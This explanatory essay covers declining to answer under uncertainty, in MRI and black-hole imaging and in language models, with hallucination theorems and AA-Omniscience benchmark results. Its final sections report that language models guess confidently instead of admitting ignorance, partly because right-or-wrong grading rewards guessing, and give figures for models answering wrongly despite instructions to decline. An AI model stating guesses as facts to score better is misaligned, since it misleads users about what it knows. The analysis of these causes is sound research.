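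## Declining to fill the gap, in images and in language models

The argument that fabrication is unavoidable depends on the software always returning one complete, realistic image. Software that returned nothing would never fabricate, but it would also withhold many correct images. In the two-pixel example, always answering (10, 0) is wrong for 100 of 1,000 objects. The software has no way to identify those 100, so it can avoid the false images only by also withholding the 900 correct ones.

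Most forms of abstention are less drastic. Software can blur or cover the uncertain parts of an image, show several candidates, answer a narrower question, or ask for more data.

### Returning less than a complete image

The posterior mean blurs an image only where the possible objects differ. Edges that the data determine stay sharp, so the blur shows readers which parts of the image are uncertain. Averaging removes fine texture, but it also prevents most false details that would look realistic. It can still create false structure. If a blood vessel could lie in either of two places, the average shows two faint vessels.

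A mask covers doubtful areas with plain grey, so the image can't show false structure there. But the mask also hides the broad shapes that the data determined. In accelerated MRI, the skipped frequencies contribute to every part of the image, so a strict mask could cover most of it.

A looser mask can miss unlikely but important details. Suppose the software covers every pixel whose standard deviation across draws exceeds 10 grey levels, and a possible lesion is 100 levels brighter than healthy tissue. If the lesion's posterior probability is 30%, the standard deviation is 46 and the mask covers the area. If the probability is 0.5%, the standard deviation is only 7 and the area stays visible. The reader may then take everything left visible as confirmed.

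A reader can't see the alternatives in a blur or a mask, so software can show several candidates instead. Iagaru and colleagues allow a method to output a credible set, which is a set of images whose total posterior probability is at least a chosen level. For a reading of 10, the image (10, 0) has a probability of 90%, so that image alone is a valid 90% set and the reader sees no alternative. A 95% set must also include (0, 10).

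The number of candidates can grow quickly. If a scan leaves open whether each of ten details is present, there are 1,024 combinations, and at most one is completely right. Iagaru and colleagues measure a set's error by its worst member, because in some applications a single hallucinated image is a problem. By that measure, showing both (10, 0) and (0, 10) has an error of 14.1, the same as showing only the wrong one. Telling the reader that one of the two must be false does not lower the error. Candidates from an overconfident sampler can also agree with one another and all be wrong.

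No study seems to have tested how radiologists make diagnoses from masked scans or from sets of candidate reconstructions. The nearest evidence comes from charts and weather maps. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) showed people an animated series of random draws. Viewers were more accurate at judging how often one quantity would exceed another than they were with static charts of the same uncertainty.

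*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) describes a drawback of showing several candidates. Participants saw maps with several possible hurricane tracks and estimated how much damage an offshore oil rig would suffer. They expected more damage when one of the tracks crossed the rig. A radiologist shown several candidate reconstructions might similarly give too much weight to the one that shows a tumour, although a scan is a very different display and radiologists have training that these participants lacked.

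A program can also compute a single quantity without drawing a picture. If the data determine that quantity, as with an estimable sum, the answer needs no prior and contains no invented detail. But the user has to choose the quantity in advance and can't notice anything unexpected. The answer may also seem to rule out more than it does, since a patch with normal average brightness can still contain a bright spot.

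Only the last option, taking more measurements, can shrink the null space, and only if the new data differ in kind from the existing data. It requires more scanner time or exposes the patient to more radiation, and the patient may already have gone home.

Hospitals also need a rule for when to order a second scan. If radiologists order one only when the first looks abnormal, they will catch false lesions but not false healthy tissue. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a lesion that the first scan can't show, and the software fills in healthy tissue for everyone. Nobody would order a second scan, and all 10 lesions would be missed. A better rule would depend on how much the image could vary and still fit the data, which the software can estimate before anyone looks at the image.

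### The first black hole image

Astronomers used several of these options when they made the first image of a black hole. In April 2017, the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, observed the centre of the galaxy M87 on four nights from the five sites where it was visible. Each pair of sites measures one spatial frequency of the image at a time, and the Earth's rotation slowly changes that frequency. The data therefore resemble an MRI scan with most of k-space missing.

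The atmosphere also delays the signal at each site by an unknown amount, which ruins the phase of each measurement. The astronomers therefore used combinations of measurements in which the delays cancel. If the errors at three sites are a, b and c, the errors for the three pairs are a − b, b − c and c − a. These add up to zero, so the sum of the three phases is reliable. Using only these sums loses some information, such as the object's exact position in the sky.

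*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) describes how the collaboration first split its imaging experts into four teams, which worked for seven weeks without comparing results. Two teams used CLEAN, a traditional method that builds the image from point sources, and two used methods that minimise a data misfit plus a penalty. All four obtained a ring that was brighter in the south and about 40 microarcseconds across, roughly as wide as an orange on the Moon would look from Earth.

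The teams' agreement was not fully independent evidence, because they used the same data, with the same gaps, and all knew that general relativity predicted a ring. The collaboration therefore tested its software on synthetic data from four invented objects: a ring, a crescent, a disk without a hole, and a pair of blobs. It ran three programs with nearly 50,000 combinations of settings and kept about 2,000 that reproduced the invented objects well and fitted the real data. Settings that turned every object into a ring would have failed on the disk and the blobs.

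The image shown to the public was an average of the three programs' results, each blurred to the same resolution. The collaboration also limited its published measurements to what the data could support. It gave the ring's diameter as 42 ± 3 microarcseconds, but gave only an upper limit of 20 microarcseconds for the ring's width and a lower limit of 10 to 1 for the contrast between the ring and its dark centre.

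In 2022, Miyoshi, Kato and Makino reconstructed the same data in *The Jet and Resolved Features of the Central Supermassive Black Hole of M87* and found a bright core with knots and a jet, but no ring. They argued that the collaboration's ring, about 40 microarcseconds across, was an artifact of too small a field of view and a gap in the data, since the network had no pairs of sites sensitive to stripes that far apart. As evidence, they showed that simulated data from a single point could also produce a ring.

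The collaboration replied that Miyoshi and colleagues had misunderstood its data and methods, and pointed to other groups that had recovered the ring. One of these reanalyses, Carilli and Thyagarajan's *Hybrid Mapping of the Black Hole Shadow in M87* (2022), ran a traditional method from five different starting guesses, including a point, a disk and a ring. Every guess produced an object about 44 microarcseconds across with a dimmer centre. The disk and the ring produced a clear ring and fitted the data better, while the other guesses produced something less ring-like. The size and the dim centre are therefore better supported than the sharpness of the ring, which depends on the starting guess.

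*The persistent shadow of the supermassive black hole of M87* (2024) reports new observations that the network made in 2018 with an additional telescope in Greenland. The ring had the same diameter as in 2017, but its brightest part had moved by about 30 degrees. If the ring had been an artefact of gaps in the 2017 coverage, its size might have changed when the coverage changed. However, most of the sites were the same in both years, so some gaps remained. The evidence strongly favours the ring, but readers who saw only the 2019 image could not have known how much of the image came from the data.

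### When a language model must state false facts

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from a large amount of text and writes by sampling likely words. If someone asks for an obscure person's birthday, many answers are plausible, and the training text may not show which is true. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some models must then produce false statements, even if every statement in the training text is true.

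Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no rule that a model could learn. Suppose a million training posts each report one such fact, and 200,000 of the facts appear exactly once. A classic statistical method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates that about 20% of new posts will report facts missing from the training set. The method works because the number of facts seen only once indicates how many others the collection narrowly missed.

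A model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the probability that it generates a piece of information matches, on average, how often that information occurs in real text. To be calibrated here, about 20% of the model's output must be statements it has not seen. If the share were smaller, the model would generate familiar statements too often. Its training doesn't show which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false, so almost all of that 20% will be false.

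The simplest version of the bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. It assumes that every unseen statement is, on average, equally likely to be true, and that none is far more likely than the rest. Kalai and Vempala use everyday posts about who ate what, where and why as an example, and imagine that half of these occur once. With a million posts and a million false statements for every true one, a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate at least 49% of the time.

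The bound can also be uninformative. A birthday has only 364 wrong answers for each right one, so the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82, and the right-hand side falls below zero if 20% of birthdays appear once. *Innovation* (2026) examines a more general version that drops the assumption about equally likely statements, and notes that this version also becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough.

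In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), mainly OpenAI researchers, obtained a much tighter result for questions such as people's birthdays. They turned generation into a yes-or-no problem by using the model to classify an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from small corrections and miscalibration, the model's rate of false output is at least twice the classifier's error rate. If the classifier wrongly rejects the 20% of true statements that the training text did not cover, it errs on 10% of the mix, so the model's rate of false output is at least 20%, before those adjustments.

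For birthdays, their corrections come to about 2 percentage points with 100 million training examples, so a calibrated model would still be wrong at least 18% of the time. They also proved that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to the share of facts seen once, so that share is roughly the lowest error rate such a model can achieve for this kind of fact.

The theorem closely resembles the results on realism in imaging. A posterior sampler draws rare lesions at the right overall rate but puts them in the wrong patients, and a calibrated model produces unfamiliar birthdays at the right rate but attaches them to the wrong people. In both cases, matching the overall distribution requires producing details that the system can't assign to the right individuals.

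Calibration here concerns how often a model makes different assertions, not the probabilities it states. A model that generated the reply "there is a 1 in 365 chance that it is 3 March" would be calibrated in the ordinary sense without stating anything false. The theorem limits what a model can assert at realistic frequencies, but does not prevent it from reporting its uncertainty accurately.

### Answering "I don't know"

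Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and declines everything else also makes no errors. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are trained just to imitate text. The theorem is consistent with this because a model that always declines is badly miscalibrated, since most documents people write don't say "I don't know."

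For each false output it avoids by declining, a language model can give up far fewer true ones than the two-pixel software does. If a model guesses the birthdays of 365 people without ever having seen them, it will get about one right and 364 wrong, so declining avoids about 364 false statements and gives up about one true one. The two-pixel software gives up nine true images for every false one it avoids, because its prior is much more informative.

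How much usefulness is lost by declining also depends on whether the system can identify the difficult cases. A language model may have learned Einstein's birthday but not an obscure person's, and Kalai and Vempala cite research showing that a model's internal state can help reveal when it is hallucinating. The model can therefore answer when asked for Einstein's birthday and decline when asked for the other. An imaging program can likewise treat a clear scan differently from an ambiguous one, but it can't distinguish two patients whose scans are identical.

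Models still guess, and Kalai and colleagues largely blame the way developers test them. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers this way. Right-or-wrong grading favours the single most probable answer because a compromise between two dates earns nothing, whereas squared error in imaging favours a blurred compromise.

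"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns one point, declining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. The two-pixel software is right 90% of the time, so at the higher target its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for declining. A doctor who considers a false image more than nine times as harmful as a correct one is useful should prefer that the software decline.

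The comparison between images and language has limits. Imaging researchers usually know the forward operator, so before training a network they can calculate which details the data leave open. No comparable operator connects a fact about the world to the text people write about it. How often a fact appears in the training text is a partial substitute, but users rarely have access to that text.

This also means that a language model has no general equivalent of a data-consistency check. Tasks such as summarising a document are an exception, because software can compare the summary with the source. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make false statements about a supplied text, since a program that can verify them can filter them out. Such statements correspond to image details that contradict the measurements. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical need for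 errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in facts that the training text repeats often, such as the titles of published articles. Models do invent article titles, so those errors must have other causes.

The other difference is that someone has usually written down the fact a language model is missing. A model with a search tool can look up a birthday, but the missing lines of a particular patient's scan are not recorded anywhere, and the nearest equivalent to searching is to take another measurement. However, Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful, and that searching may not help with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word.

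### How often models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures what models do when they can't look anything up. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 difficult questions on subjects including law, health and software. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

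incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

which leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. The version in use since October 2026 has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

Leading models differed widely on this version in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The published accuracy figures and net scores (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect) allow a rough estimate of what three of these models did with 100 questions.

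| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

Argon had the lowest rate of the three and answered the fewest questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate but was more accurate than every model except Claude Fable 5.2. Its 59% applies only to the questions it did not answer correctly. It answered more questions correctly than Opus 5.5, so these were fewer than 35 in 100, and it gave wrong answers to about 20 or fewer.

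A model can get a low rate without knowing anything, since one that declined every question would score 0%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have had a net score of zero on the original test, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tried. Artificial Analysis later recorded a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Learning more can even raise the rate. Suppose Argon learned the answers to 40 of the 50 questions it had declined or answered only in part, and nothing else changed. It would still give two wrong answers, but the number of questions without a full, correct answer would fall from 52 to 12, so its rate would rise from 4% to 17%.

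The rate also depends on the questions. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon's rate as 15% on the earlier version of the test. The firm then removed questions that were public or had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The fall to 4% on the new version therefore doesn't show that Argon had become more cautious.

Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Opus 5.5 leads the three models in the table with 65 points. Deducting one point per wrong answer, as the firm's net score does, puts Carbon first with 54. With a nine-point penalty, the scores are roughly 30 for Argon, 15 for Carbon and −90 for Opus 5.5, although a model told about the heavier penalty might decline more often.
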